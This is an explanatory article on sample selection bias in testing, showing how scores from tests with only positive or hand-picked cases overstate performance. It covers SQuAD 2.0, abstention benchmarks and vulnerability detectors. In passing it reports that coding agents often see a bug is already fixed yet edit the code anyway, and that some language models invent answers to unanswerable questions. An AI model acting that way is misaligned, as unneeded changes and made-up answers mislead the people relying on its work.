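# Testing a model only on selected cases: sample selection bias and overestimated performance

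## What it means to test a model on selected cases

Sample selection bias is the error that arises when the labelled cases are not a random sample of the cases the model will handle. A label is the right answer for a case, which developers use to train and score the model. Labels often exist only for cases that passed an earlier filter. For example, a lender learns who repays only among the applicants it approved, and an advertiser learns who buys only among the people who clicked. The developer trains the model on those cases, tests it on more like them, and then uses it on everyone.

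Economists encountered the problem first because survey samples include only people who chose to respond. James Heckman published a correction for linear regression in 1979. *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (Zadrozny, 2004) restated the problem for classifiers, which are models that sort cases into classes. Credit analysts call a version of it reject inference, and researchers studying lending, hiring and medicine have recently used the name "selective labels".

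In a simple example, developers build a program that locates faults in software. They test it on 100 files that they know to be faulty, comparing the line it names with the line that needs repair. It is right on 80 of them, so its test score is 80%. A company then runs the program on 1,000 files, made up of the same 100 faulty files and 900 without faults. The program always names a line, because its developers gave it no way to report that a file has no fault. It is right on the same 80 files and wrong on the other 920, so its score in use is 8%.

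The two percentages differ because they describe different sets of files, not because the program got worse after the test or someone miscounted. The 1,000 files are the target population, meaning all the cases on which people will use the model. The selection indicator s is 1 for cases in the labelled data and 0 for all others, so here s = 1 for the 100 faulty files and s = 0 for the 900 sound ones. A restricted test uses only cases selected in the same way as the training set.

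Researchers still test the strongest current models only on selected cases. Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, planted one faulty line in each of several hundred short Python programs and asked coding agents to identify it. The prompt told the agents that the program contained one injected bug. Working from the source code alone, the agents located between 96.7% and 99.9% of the faults. This is a sound measure of how well an agent finds a fault that is certainly there, which is what the study needed to compare agents with and without a debugger. It doesn't show how the same agents would handle a program that might have no bug.

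### The size of the gap

Suppose the target population has N cases, of which n are selected. The model gets w₁ of the selected cases wrong and w₀ of the rest. Its error on all cases is (w₁ + w₀)/N. Split that fraction in two, and multiply and divide each part by the size of its own group:

error on all cases = (n/N) × (w₁/n) + ((N − n)/N) × (w₀/(N − n))

Here n/N is the share of cases that are selected, written P(s=1), and w₁/n is the error that the restricted test measures. The other two fractions are the same quantities for the cases left out. So:

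error on all cases = P(s=1) × error on selected cases + P(s=0) × error on the rest

Since P(s=1) is 1 − P(s=0), subtracting the error on selected cases from both sides leaves the gap between the true error and the restricted one:

gap = P(s=0) × (error on the rest − error on selected cases)

In the fault-location example, P(s=0) is 0.9, the error on the selected files is 0.2, and the error on the rest is 1, because any location named in a file without a fault is wrong. The gap between the overall error and the error on the selected files is therefore 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. Adding this to 0.2 gives an overall error of 0.92, which matches the 920 wrong answers in 1,000.

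The formula holds for any score that is an average over single cases. A developer can measure the error on selected cases from the labelled data and find P(s=0) by counting the unlabelled cases, but cannot measure the error on the rest from the labelled data. If the filter removed only 1% of cases, the restricted score can be off by at most one percentage point. In the example the filter removed 90%, so the score can be off by at most 90 percentage points.

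The gap can also be negative. Suppose a second program can report no fault, does as well as the first on the 100 faulty files, and wrongly reports a fault in only 5% of the 900 sound ones. Its restricted score is again 80%. On all 1,000 files it is right 80 + 855 = 935 times, an error of 6.5%, so the restricted test made it look worse than it is. The two programs have the same restricted score, but their accuracy on all the files differs by more than 85 percentage points.

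Testing on selected cases overestimates a model's performance if the selection removed hard cases and underestimates it if the selection removed easy ones. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, discuss research on predicting autism that left out borderline cases. Those are often the hardest to diagnose, so leaving them out probably made the results too good. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulates both kinds of selection. Cases closer to the boundary between the classes, where prediction is difficult, are more likely to have labels in one simulation and less likely in the other.

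### Three kinds of selection

How the filter works matters as much as how many cases it removes. Zadrozny classified filters by what the selection indicator depends on, given the recorded inputs x and the label y, and matched these classes to statisticians' terms for missing data.

Selection completely at random depends on neither x nor y, as when an auditor draws invoice numbers from a hat. The sampled invoices then differ from the others only by chance, so the two errors in the gap formula are equal on average, and the restricted score is a fair estimate of the true one.

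In selection on features, whether a case is selected depends only on its recorded inputs. Statisticians call this "missing at random" (MAR), a name that often misleads newcomers. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients, half of them over sixty, and its doctors use age alone to decide who gets a confirming test, ordering it for 450 of the older patients and 50 of the younger ones. A model that predicts the illness errs on 10% of older patients and 30% of younger ones, whether or not they had the test. Among the 500 tested patients it makes 45 + 15 = 60 errors, or 12%. Among all 1,000 it makes 50 + 150 = 200, or 20%. Evaluating the model only on tested patients therefore understates its error by eight percentage points, because older patients make up 90% of the tested group but only 50% of the clinic.

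In selection on the outcome, whether a case is selected depends on its label even once the inputs are known. Statisticians call this "missing not at random" (MNAR). Suppose a hospital records which patients relapse in the year after an operation, but some who relapse go elsewhere for treatment and are missing from its records. Of 100 patients with the same history, 40 relapse and 20 of those 40 go missing. The hospital sees 20 relapses among the remaining 80 patients and estimates the risk at 25%, when it is 40%. The filter in the clinic changed the mix of patients, whereas this one changes the apparent relation between a patient's history and the outcome.

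Zadrozny listed selection that depends only on the label as a separate case, which counts here as selection on the outcome. The fault-location test is an extreme example because files without faults had no chance of being selected, so the labelled data contain no examples of that class.

Whether a filter selects only on features depends on which of its criteria were recorded. If doctors choose patients for a treatment by age and blood pressure, and both are in the record, selection is on features. If they also consider how ill the patient looks, and nobody records that, then two patients with identical records can have different chances of treatment for a reason related to their outcomes. Zadrozny advised including in x every variable that affected selection, even one with no direct bearing on the outcome. She granted that this may be impossible, but defended the assumption of selection on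 features as more realistic than the usual assumption of no selection. *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues, 2024) adopts the assumption for the same reason, although one of its leading examples is patients lost to follow-up, who may well be missing because of what happened to them. Being more realistic than assuming no selection is a weak reason to base a corrected score on this assumption.

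Selection on features is closely related to covariate shift, a situation in which the distribution of inputs differs between test and use while the relation of label to input stays the same. The link follows from the rule for conditional probability. Among selected cases, the share with inputs x is

P(x | s=1) = P(x) × P(s=1 | x) / P(s=1)

For the clinic's older patients this is 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.9, the 90% found above. Selection has changed the distribution of inputs without changing how the label depends on the input. Once x is known, s carries no further information about y, so P(y | x, s=1) = P(y | x). Selection on features is therefore a form of covariate shift whenever it changes the mix of inputs.

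Covariate shift does not always come from sample selection, as Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) point out in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, correcting earlier writers who had used "covariate shift" and "sample selection bias" as synonyms. Selection can only remove cases from the target population, so any case in the labelled data must also be possible in use. If a children's hospital adopts a model trained at a hospital for adults, there is covariate shift (provided the relation of symptoms to disease is the same at all ages), but selecting from sick children could not have produced the adult training data. Selection on the outcome generally does not produce covariate shift, because it changes the relation of label to input, as in the relapse example.

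### Why a held-out test does not reveal the problem

A model can look too good on the data it learned from, so developers hold back some labelled cases for testing. In an ordinary held-out split, they might set aside a random fifth of the cases, train the model on the rest, and score it on that fifth. In cross-validation, they repeat this with a different fifth each time until every labelled case has been tested once, then average the scores.

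The random draw comes after the filter, so whatever kept a sound file out of the labelled data also kept it out of every fifth of that data. No round of cross-validation contains a case with s = 0, so each round estimates the error given s = 1. Kimura and Hino (2024) give a formal version in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* for leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests on one case at a time. Its estimate of the error is almost unbiased when the training data and the cases in use come from the same distribution, but not under covariate shift.

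Testing on more files selected in the same way does not remove the bias. A score of 80% on 100 faulty files has a standard error of about four percentage points. With 10,000 faulty files, the standard error would shrink to 0.4 points, but the developers would still be measuring performance on the wrong population. Agreement between rounds of cross-validation is not reassuring either, because every round uses files that passed the same filter.

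Selection can distort a model's test score even when it leaves the model itself unchanged. Zadrozny generated 1,000 artificial points, kept some of them with a probability that rose with the value of the input, and fitted a logistic regression (a model that turns inputs into the probability of a class) to the full set and to the selected one. The two curves were the same, because the fit depends on how the label relates to the input, and selection on features does not change that relation. An error rate, however, is an average over all inputs, so it changes with their mix. She concluded that correcting for selection matters more in testing than in training, and that evaluation is "always affected". The gap formula allows one exception, a model whose error happens to be the same on both groups, but a developer who sees only one group cannot recognise it.

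Unlabelled cases can help reveal a selection problem. The clinic can see that tested and untested patients differ in age. It cannot see whether, among patients of the same age and history, the tested ones were sicker, because it has no results for the others. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) propose a way to estimate a model's performance before it goes into use. They note that the data cannot directly test the assumption that selection depends only on recorded features. Their motivating case is the instruments that help doctors with diagnosis and triage. Outcomes exist only for patients who had follow-up tests or treatment, and existing clinical policy, sometimes the instrument itself, influenced who had them.

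Two better-known errors can also make a test score too high. Overfitting means that the model has learned accidental patterns in its training cases, and a held-out split exposes it because those patterns do not recur in the held-out cases. Leakage usually means that the model had information in training that it will lack in use, such as a copy of a test case. A restricted test can mislead even when training and test data are completely separate. Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage more broadly and include unrepresentative test sets.

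### Precision, prevalence, AUC and calibration

The examples so far have used accuracy, the share of all answers that are right. Accuracy is a poor measure of performance when one kind of case is rare. A program that reported "no fault" for every file would be right on 900 of the company's 1,000 files but would miss all 100 faulty ones.

Prevalence is the share of cases in a population that are positive, meaning that they have the thing sought. It is 10% among the company's files and 100% in the restricted test. Precision is the share of a model's positive reports that are correct. The program that always names a location has a precision of 80% in the test and 8% in use. The second program, which can report no fault, names a location in all 100 faulty files and in 45 sound ones. Of those 145 reports, 80 are correct, so its precision is 55% even though its accuracy is 93.5%. Precision tends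 to fall as prevalence falls, because each additional sound file is another chance for a false report. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022) cites detectors that were highly accurate on test sets made in the same way as their training sets, but had a precision on real software repositories of 2% in one study and under 10% in another.

AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. A test set of only faulty files has no negative cases, so it cannot be used to compute the AUC of a model that predicts whether a file is faulty.

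A model is well calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, for example when about 25 of 100 patients given a 25% risk of relapse do relapse. The hospital that lost track of half its relapsing patients would find this agreement in a restricted test, even though the true relapse rate among patients given that prediction is 40%. The same test might still give the correct AUC. If relapsing patients leave at the same rate whatever their history, those who remain are a random half of the relapsing patients, and the model ranks them against the healthy ones as well as it would have ranked them all.

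### Four responses, and where they disagree

The most direct response to selection bias is to add the missing cases to the test. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), for example, tested code-review agents on 265 changes that introduced a flaw and on the fixed version of each. Where labels for the missing cases cannot be obtained, analysts may use importance weights to make the labelled cases represent the target population. Others use what they know or assume about the selection process to derive either a corrected model, as Heckman did, or a range in which the true error must lie. Designers of advertising and shopping systems have tried to train models on all items shown to users, whether or not users clicked them.

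The people who favour these responses disagree about whether a restricted test overestimates or underestimates a model's performance. The second fault-location program shows that it could, in theory, underestimate performance, so a developer cannot safely treat the score as an upper limit. Supporters also disagree about whether anyone can correct the score without collecting new labels, which depends largely on how much of the selection the recorded features explain. Finally, they disagree about whether training over the entire space removes the bias, since a shopper who never clicked on an item leaves no record of whether a click would have led to a purchase.

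## Tests in which every case has an answer to find

Adding the missing cases to a test is most practical when the right response to them is obvious. A lender cannot learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, but a model should report "no fault" for a file that has none, and should decline to answer a question that the text does not answer. Cases of these last two kinds are missing only because someone designed the test without them. The best evidence of what happens when they are added comes from reading comprehension, where researchers published the same test first without unanswerable questions and then with them.

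### Why a reading system could not decline

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) released *SQuAD*, a collection of more than 100,000 questions that paid online workers had written about Wikipedia passages. Each answer was a span, an unbroken run of words from the passage. Researchers scored systems by F1, which compares the words of a system's answer with those of a reference answer. It combines the share of the system's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that the system found, and it is low if either share is low. The average over all questions runs from 0 to 100. Version 1.1 of SQuAD became the standard test, and every question in it had an answer, so guessing never lowered a system's score.

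*BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced Google's language model of that name, gives a typical rule for choosing a span. The model turns each word i of the passage into a list of numbers, T_i, which represents the word in the context of the passage and the question. Training also produces two more lists, S for the start of an answer and E for its end. Multiplying S and T_i entry by entry and adding up the results gives S·T_i, the score of word i as a starting point. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

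P(answer starts at word i) = e^(S·T_i) / Σ_j e^(S·T_j)

The sum is over all the words, and the end of the answer is handled the same way, with E in place of S. The score of the span from word i to word j is S·T_i + E·T_j, and the system returns the highest-scoring span that does not end before it starts.

One span always scores highest, so the system always returns an answer, and the probabilities don't show whether the passage contains one. Suppose three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0 as the start of the answer. Softmax gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If nothing in the passage fits the question and the scores are −8, −9 and −10, the probabilities are the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

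Clark and Gardner (2017), in *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension*, identified this as one reason why a system's confidence scores could not be compared between passages that held the answer and passages that did not. They suspected that another reason was that a system trained only on passages with answers can learn shortcuts that work only when an answer is certain to be there, such as picking any phrase of the right type. When asked "Who was Warsz?", their system gave a higher confidence score to "Maria Sklodowska-Curie", from a passage about famous people born in Warsaw, than to "nobleman", from the passage that described Warsz.

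To see how much this mattered, they joined all the paragraphs of each article into one document. The ordinary system, trained only on paragraphs with answers, began to do worse once it read more than two paragraphs. They trained another version on paragraphs without answers as well, and put the scores of different paragraphs through a single softmax. This version reached an F1 of 72.4 with 15 paragraphs. On the standard test, with one paragraph that always held the answer, the ordinary system had scored slightly higher than the new version, 80.8 to 80.2, even though it was worse at reading whole documents.

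### What the fall from 86 to 66 measured

Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, added 53,775 unanswerable questions to SQuAD to make SQuAD 2.0. They asked workers to write up to five questions about a paragraph that could not be answered from that paragraph alone. Each question had to mention something in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. The workers also saw existing answerable questions, which encouraged them to write unanswerable questions that resembled them. One paragraph describes wildlife laws that met little opposition. A worker asked, "Which laws faced significant opposition?", for which "later laws" is a plausible wrong answer. The researchers inspected 100 of the new questions and found that 93 were unanswerable.

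Under the new scoring rule, declining an unanswerable question earns full marks and answering it earns zero. Of the 8,862 test questions, 4,332 are unanswerable, so a program that declines every question scores 48.9, and a system that never declines can score at most 51.1. The strongest system in the study, a version of Clark and Gardner's reader with better word representations, had scored 85.8 on SQuAD 1.1. If it had kept that score on the answerable questions and answered all the others, it would have scored about 44, less than the program that declines everything.

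The researchers did not run that experiment. They retrained all their systems on SQuAD 2.0, using versions that could decline to answer. The widely quoted fall from 85.8 to 66.3 is therefore the difference between two systems of the same design, each trained for its own test. People scored 89.5 on SQuAD 2.0.

BERT's method lets a system decline to answer. The input begins with a marker that is not a word of the passage, and the model scores this marker as if it were a span. The system answers only if the best real span outscores the marker by more than a threshold. Developers choose the threshold that gives the highest F1 on a separate set of questions. A span that outscores all the others can therefore still be rejected if its score is too low relative to the marker's.

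Another experiment by Rajpurkar and colleagues shows how much of the fall came from the way the workers wrote their questions. The researchers combined the same answerable questions with a roughly equal number of computer-generated unanswerable ones. One method paired a question with a different paragraph from the same article, and the other replaced names, numbers and adjectives in the question by rule. They trained and tested the systems on each mixture. The best system scored 83.0 with the mismatched paragraphs and 89.6 with the edited questions, but 67.6 with the questions people had written.

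Adding easy unanswerable questions therefore lowered a retrained system's score little, if at all, from the 85.8 on SQuAD 1.1, although that score comes from a somewhat different set of questions. Writing the unanswerable questions adversarially lowered the score by 15 to 22 points, enough to account for nearly all of the fall. The restricted test hid a different and larger problem, which is that a system would lose about 42 points if it were given a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions without retraining. Retraining can recover much of that loss, but developers had little reason to retrain while their test contained no unanswerable questions.

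These scores are now history. BERT reached 83.1 before the end of 2018, and several systems had passed the human score by January 2021.

### Questions that people really ask

Workers wrote SQuAD's unanswerable questions on purpose, but people looking for information often ask such questions by accident. In *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, Asai and Choi (2020) studied two collections of questions from people who did not know the answers. Natural Questions contains queries typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia page, and TyDi QA contains questions by native speakers of 11 languages. In the training data, 50.1% of the questions in Natural Questions and 59.9% of those in TyDi QA could not be answered from any single paragraph of the page.

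The researchers tested strong systems only on whether they answered when they should and declined when they should. The systems were right on 82.5% of Natural Questions and 79.4% of TyDi QA, compared with 94.1% on SQuAD 2.0. Always giving the more common of the two responses would have scored 58.9%, 58.2% and 50.0% respectively. The comparison is loose, because each dataset had its own system and the Wikipedia pages in Natural Questions averaged 131 paragraphs, while each SQuAD question came with only one. Even so, SQuAD's deliberately deceptive unanswerable questions were easier to recognise than the natural ones.

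Part of the reason is that natural questions can be unanswerable in less obvious ways. The page may answer half the question or spread the answer over several paragraphs. The question may also rest on a mistake, as in "what harry potter movie came out in 2008", when none did because the studio had postponed the sixth film. The labels are also less certain. On Natural Questions, two annotators agreed about whether a question had an answer only 78.9% of the time, and some questions marked unanswerable had an answer on the page that the annotator had missed. Putting real missing cases into a test therefore takes more work than the simple fault-location example suggests.

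Some test designers collected unanswerable questions and then removed them. NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, originally included about 9.5% unanswerable questions, but its creators dropped them. When Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, restored them, their BERT system scored 60.1, against 66.8 in earlier work without them. The two systems differed, so the gap is only a rough indication of the effect. Davis (2021), in *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts*, notes that in most collections of questions about images, every question has an answer in the image. In one collection, made by blind and visually impaired people who photographed things and asked about them, 28% of the questions had no answer in the image.

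### What current language models do

Current language models can decline in plain words, so their design does not force them to answer. How often they decline when they should varies greatly between models.

*SAGE-QA* (2026) tested models on 10,000 SQuAD 2.0 questions. A Claude model answered 8.5% of the unanswerable questions and a Gemini model 11.3%. Three open-weight models answered between 28.9% and 51.1% of them before further training on the task. Gemini exactly matched the reference answer on 283 more answerable questions than Claude, but it also answered 138 more unanswerable ones. Its net lead was 145 questions, about half of what a test on the answerable questions alone would have shown. Two versions of Llama, trained further for the task, gave almost the same number of right answers, but the larger one correctly declined 327 more questions. SQuAD 2.0 has been public since 2018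 and may be in the training data of any of these models, so the results may overstate their performance.

Results on newer questions are less reassuring. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes an entry in a contest on answering conversational questions from supplied documents. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model, did about equally well on 285 answerable questions. On 97 questions that the documents did not answer, Claude declined 79.4% of the time and Qwen 23.7%, and Qwen often invented an answer. Every model did worst on 78 underspecified questions, which had several possible meanings or left out a needed detail. Claude scored 0.34 on these, against 0.78 on the answerable ones. The contest's organisers observed that models tend to settle on one plausible reading, even when the prompt tells them to ask for more information.

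*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 collections of questions to test 20 models. Some questions had no known answer, some left out information, and others rested on a false premise or asked about something that had since changed. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at it, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which that training covers. The models tested are now more than a year old, and the newer results above suggest that the best models have improved. Reasoning may still help a model recognise an unsolvable problem without making it decline. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models' internal states carried information about whether a problem could be solved, but that the models often failed to act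 on it.

A model should not score well on these tests by declining every question, so AbstentionBench includes answerable questions from each collection. In the version that *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used, 44.7% of the 8,220 prompts were unanswerable. Nor should a model be able to identify unanswerable questions by their wording. Asai and Choi found that a classifier that saw only the question, not the page, correctly predicted whether there was an answer for 72.7% of Natural Questions. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) avoids this by using each of 194 multiple-choice questions twice, always with an option to abstain. One version includes the correct answer, and the other replaces it with another wrong answer. Since the question is identical, any change in how often a model abstains must come from the choices.

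### Code, video and medical scans

SWE-bench Verified, a popular test for coding agents, uses real reports of problems in open-source software. It includes a report only if developers resolved it with a code change that made at least one failing test pass, so every report in the test needs a patch. In practice, up to 49% of the bug reports in a project can be duplicates, according to a 2013 study that Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) cite in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*. They took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and applied the correct fix before giving the code to the agent. The agent should then have left the program alone, though it could still edit tests and documentation. Agents built on five models, all since superseded, made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

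Telling the agent to reproduce the problem first, and to change nothing if the problem no longer occurred, raised the share of tasks in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone from 65.0% to 80.5%. Telling it only to reproduce the problem and then fix it left the share at 65.5%. But the agent stated that the bug was already fixed about equally often under both instructions, in 81.0% and 79.5% of runs respectively. Gloaguen and colleagues concluded that agents often recognise a fixed bug but edit the code anyway, unless they are told that making no change counts as success. They suspect that training, which consists mostly of tasks that need a change, taught the agents to make changes.

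The improved prompt also led Sonnet to leave more faulty code unrepaired. In 150 further tasks, the researchers applied an incorrect patch, so the code still needed repair. Sonnet wrongly left it unchanged in 70.7% of these tasks under the basic prompt and 81.3% under the improved one. A test that added only the fixed bugs would have shown the improvement but not the increase in these errors.

In video moment retrieval, a system must find the part of a video that a given sentence describes. The standard tests include only sentences about moments that are in the video. Flanagan, Damen and Wray (2025), in *Moment of Untruth*, added sentences that described nothing in the video, and three leading systems returned a start and end time for every one. Rejecting sentences that received a low score from the system hardly helped, because the scores for present and absent moments were so similar. One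 of the systems, UniVTG, was then trained with absent moments and given a new component to decide whether the moment was there. On one dataset, it rejected 96.8% of plausible but absent moments, though it found slightly fewer of the real ones. If half of the queries describe absent moments, as in that test, the original system is right on 34% of all queries and the modified one on 80%. On a second dataset, of home videos, where similar actions occur in many videos, the modified system rejected only 64% of the plausible absent moments.

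In each pair of rows below, the two systems score similarly when there is something to find but very differently when there is not.

| Task | System | Score when there is something to find | Right response when there is nothing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in conversation | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.78 | 79.4% | *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* |
| | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.75 to 0.78 | 23.7% | |
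| Video search | UniVTG | 67.4% | 0% | Flanagan and colleagues |
| | UniVTG, modified | 63.5% | 96.8% | |
| Software repair | GPT-5.4 mini, told to edit the code | 69.0% | 36.5% | Gloaguen and colleagues |
| | GPT-5.4 mini, told it may change nothing | 65.5% | 88.5% | |

Medical imaging has a similar problem when researchers train a program to outline lesions using only scans of patients who have them. *Generalizable automated ischaemic stroke lesion segmentation with vision transformers* (2025) tested three lesion-outlining programs on 6,900 images without lesions. The one trained partly on lesion-free images marked a false lesion in 773 of the test images (11%). The same design trained without lesion-free images did so in 2,523 (37%), and an older design in 3,500 (51%). *Glance and Focus Reinforcement for Pan-cancer Screening* (2026) found the same weakness in several cancer programs, which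 outlined tumours about as well as their rivals but had high rates of false alarms on three sets of scans from healthy people.

### The objection that a restricted test measures one skill

One argument for restricted tests is that finding an answer and recognising that there is none are different skills, so it makes sense to measure them separately. For example, the comparison of coding agents with and without a debugger needed only programs that contained a fault.

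There is good evidence that finding answers and declining unanswerable questions are separate skills. Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, trained one copy of BERT on SQuAD 1.1 and another on SQuAD 2.0. On answerable questions, the first scored 88.4 and the second scored 88.5 when forced to answer, so learning to decline had not affected its ability to find answers. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reached a related conclusion about newer models. The usual method is to have a model decline when its answer is too uncertain, but telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones requires a different signal. This held for five open models and for false premises in real users' questions.

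The same experiment by Tran and colleagues also shows the limit of the argument. When the second copy of BERT was free to decline, its score on the answerable questions fell to 78.4, because it declined some that it could have answered. Two other models lost about six points in the same way. The score of 88.4 therefore applies only when the question has an answer and the system must give one. Users who do not know whether a text holds an answer cannot know when to require one from the system. A developer who compared the two copies of BERT on a test of answerable questions only would pick the one that cannot decline, because it scores ten points higher.

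A restricted score is still valid if it is reported with those conditions. UniVTG finds 67% of the moments that are in the video when it has to name one, which does not mean that it answers 67% of queries correctly. Like the error on all cases, the score in use is a weighted average. It equals P times the share of answerable queries the system gets right, plus 1 − P times the share of unanswerable queries it declines, where P is the share of queries that have an answer. Both shares should come from the same system with the same freedom to decline. Publishing them separately is more useful than publishing only the total, because the total depends on the P that the test's designers chose, which is about 0.5 in the SQuAD 2.0 test and 0.72 in the collection of questions from blind users. With both shares, readers can calculate the total for their own estimate of P.

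## Tests with too many positive cases or the wrong negatives

Some tests, such as SQuAD 2.0, include cases with nothing to find, but their designers choose how many and of what kind, and these may not match the cases the model is given in use. A developer can learn from such a test that a detector raises false alarms and still badly misjudge how many it will raise in practice.

### Precision when positive cases are rare

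Sensitivity, called recall in machine learning, is the share of positive cases that a detector flags. Specificity is the share of negative cases that it does not flag. Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and its developers test it on 10,000 cases, half of them positive. It flags 4,500 of the 5,000 positive cases and 500 of the 5,000 negative ones. Of the 5,000 cases it flags, 4,500 are positive, so its precision is 90%.

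Now suppose that only 1% of the cases the detector sees in use are positive. Out of 10,000 cases, it flags 90 of the 100 positives and 990 of the 9,900 negatives. Only 90 of its 1,080 alarms are correct, a precision of 8.3%.

If π is the prevalence, the general rule is:

true alarms / false alarms = sensitivity / (1 − specificity) × π / (1 − π)

For this detector, sensitivity / (1 − specificity) is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. In the balanced test, π / (1 − π) is 1, which gives nine true alarms for each false one. At 1% prevalence it is 1/99, which gives one true alarm for every eleven false ones. To keep 90% precision at that prevalence with the same sensitivity, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of negative cases instead of 10%.

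| Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 64% |
| 1% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 8.3% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.9% | 1.8% |

F1 combines precision and sensitivity, so here it falls as precision falls. Accuracy stays at 90% only because this detector's sensitivity and specificity are equal. When they differ, accuracy moves towards the specificity as positive cases become rarer. AUC does not depend on the ratio of positive to negative cases, because it is based on comparing one positive case with one negative case at a time.

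A developer who knows the real prevalence can therefore use the rule to correct the precision measured in a balanced test. The correction works only if the positive cases in the test are a random sample of the positive cases that occur in use, and likewise for the negative ones.

Wang and Ganapathiraju (2015), in *Evaluation of Protein-protein Interaction Predictors with Noisy Partially Labeled Data Sets*, tested a model on sets that differed in little except the share of positive cases. The model, a random forest, combines many decision trees, and they trained it to predict which pairs of yeast proteins bind to each other. About one pair in 230 is known to bind, but a fifth of the 100,000 training pairs were positive. In the test sets, 0.4%, 1%, 5% and 10% of the pairs were positive. The area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the model's average precision as it flags more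 and more cases, was 0.280 at 10% and 0.046 at 0.4%. Random guessing would score about 0.10 and 0.004, so the model did far better than chance on both tests, but most of the pairs it flagged at the realistic 0.4% would have been false positives.

Those figures come from a small 2015 model and don't show how well current predictors perform. Wang and Ganapathiraju thought that routinely testing on balanced sets helped explain why computer scientists kept announcing that they had solved the problem while biologists, who needed weeks to check a single pair in the laboratory, were unwilling to act on the predictions.

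### Negatives of the wrong kind

Correcting for prevalence does not help if the test's negative cases are unlike the real ones, because specificity is an average over different kinds of negative case. Suppose half of the sound functions (named blocks of code) in a program are short and half are long. A detector wrongly flags 2% of the short ones and 18% of the long ones, so its specificity is 90%. If nine-tenths of the negatives in the test are short, its measured specificity is 96.4%. A developer who puts that figure into the rule, with a sensitivity of 90% and a prevalence of 1%, will expect a precision of 20%, but the actual precision will be 8.3%.

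Unrepresentative negatives can also distort sensitivity, even though sensitivity is calculated only from positive cases. Most detectors produce a score, and developers choose how high it must be to trigger an alarm. If the negatives in the test are easy, a low threshold catches most positive cases with few false alarms. In use, where the negatives are harder, the same threshold produces too many false alarms, and raising it lowers the sensitivity. The positive cases may also be unrepresentative. For example, a test built from known software flaws leaves out the undiscovered ones, which may be harder to detect.

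The choice of negatives affects measured performance on PrimeVul, a collection of vulnerable and non-vulnerable functions introduced in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024). In its training data, 0.27% of the shortest fifth of functions are vulnerable, compared with 9.38% of the longest fifth. *Mitigating fix reversal* (Bian, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranked the test functions by length alone and got an AUC of 0.813. CodeBERT, a language model pretrained on code and then trained to detect vulnerabilities, got 0.836. Comparing each vulnerable function only with non-vulnerable functions of nearly the same length lowered the AUC to 0.502 for the length ranking and 0.670 for CodeBERT.

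The ratio of positive to negative cases cannot have caused the fall in AUC, since AUC does not depend on that ratio. The higher AUC might still be more relevant to a team scanning a whole program, because real programs also contain many short, harmless functions. For a team that reviews only long functions, 0.670 is more relevant.

Researchers who predict protein interactions have had two other problems with negatives. Some chose pairs of proteins from different parts of the cell, assuming that these could not interact. A model can score well on such a test by learning where proteins are found. Others drew pairs at random and assumed that none of them interacted. A few did, which made the model look slightly worse than it was. When Wang and Ganapathiraju corrected the labels of those pairs in the test, the area under the curve rose from 0.044 to 0.050 at 0.4% prevalence.

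A test can also have enough negatives overall but none in some of the categories it covers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) discusses ZeroFalse, a system that uses language models to filter out false warnings from code-checking tools. One of ZeroFalse's evaluations contained 1,449 real warnings and 525 false ones, covering ten types of weakness. Two of the types had no false warnings, so the evaluation could not measure how well ZeroFalse rejects false warnings of those types.

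### Detecting software vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. Detectors that learn from examples usually read one function at a time and label it vulnerable or not vulnerable. Researchers gather the examples from security fixes. The function before the fix is a positive case, and the negative cases are often the repaired version and other functions that the same fix left unchanged. But a company that scans its whole program mostly scans code that no security fix ever touched.

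Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues (2020) argued in *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* that existing tests did not reproduce this setting. Some used synthetic code written to illustrate a flaw, and others left out the sound functions around a vulnerable one. The researchers built a new dataset, ReVeal, from security fixes to the Chromium browser and Debian Linux. It contained the old and new versions of every changed function and the unchanged functions around them. Of its 18,169 functions, 9.2% were vulnerable. The researchers tested four published detectors on ReVeal and on an earlier dataset of real code. F1 was on average 73% lower than the published scores when they used the detectors unchanged, and 54% lower when they retrained the detectors on real code.

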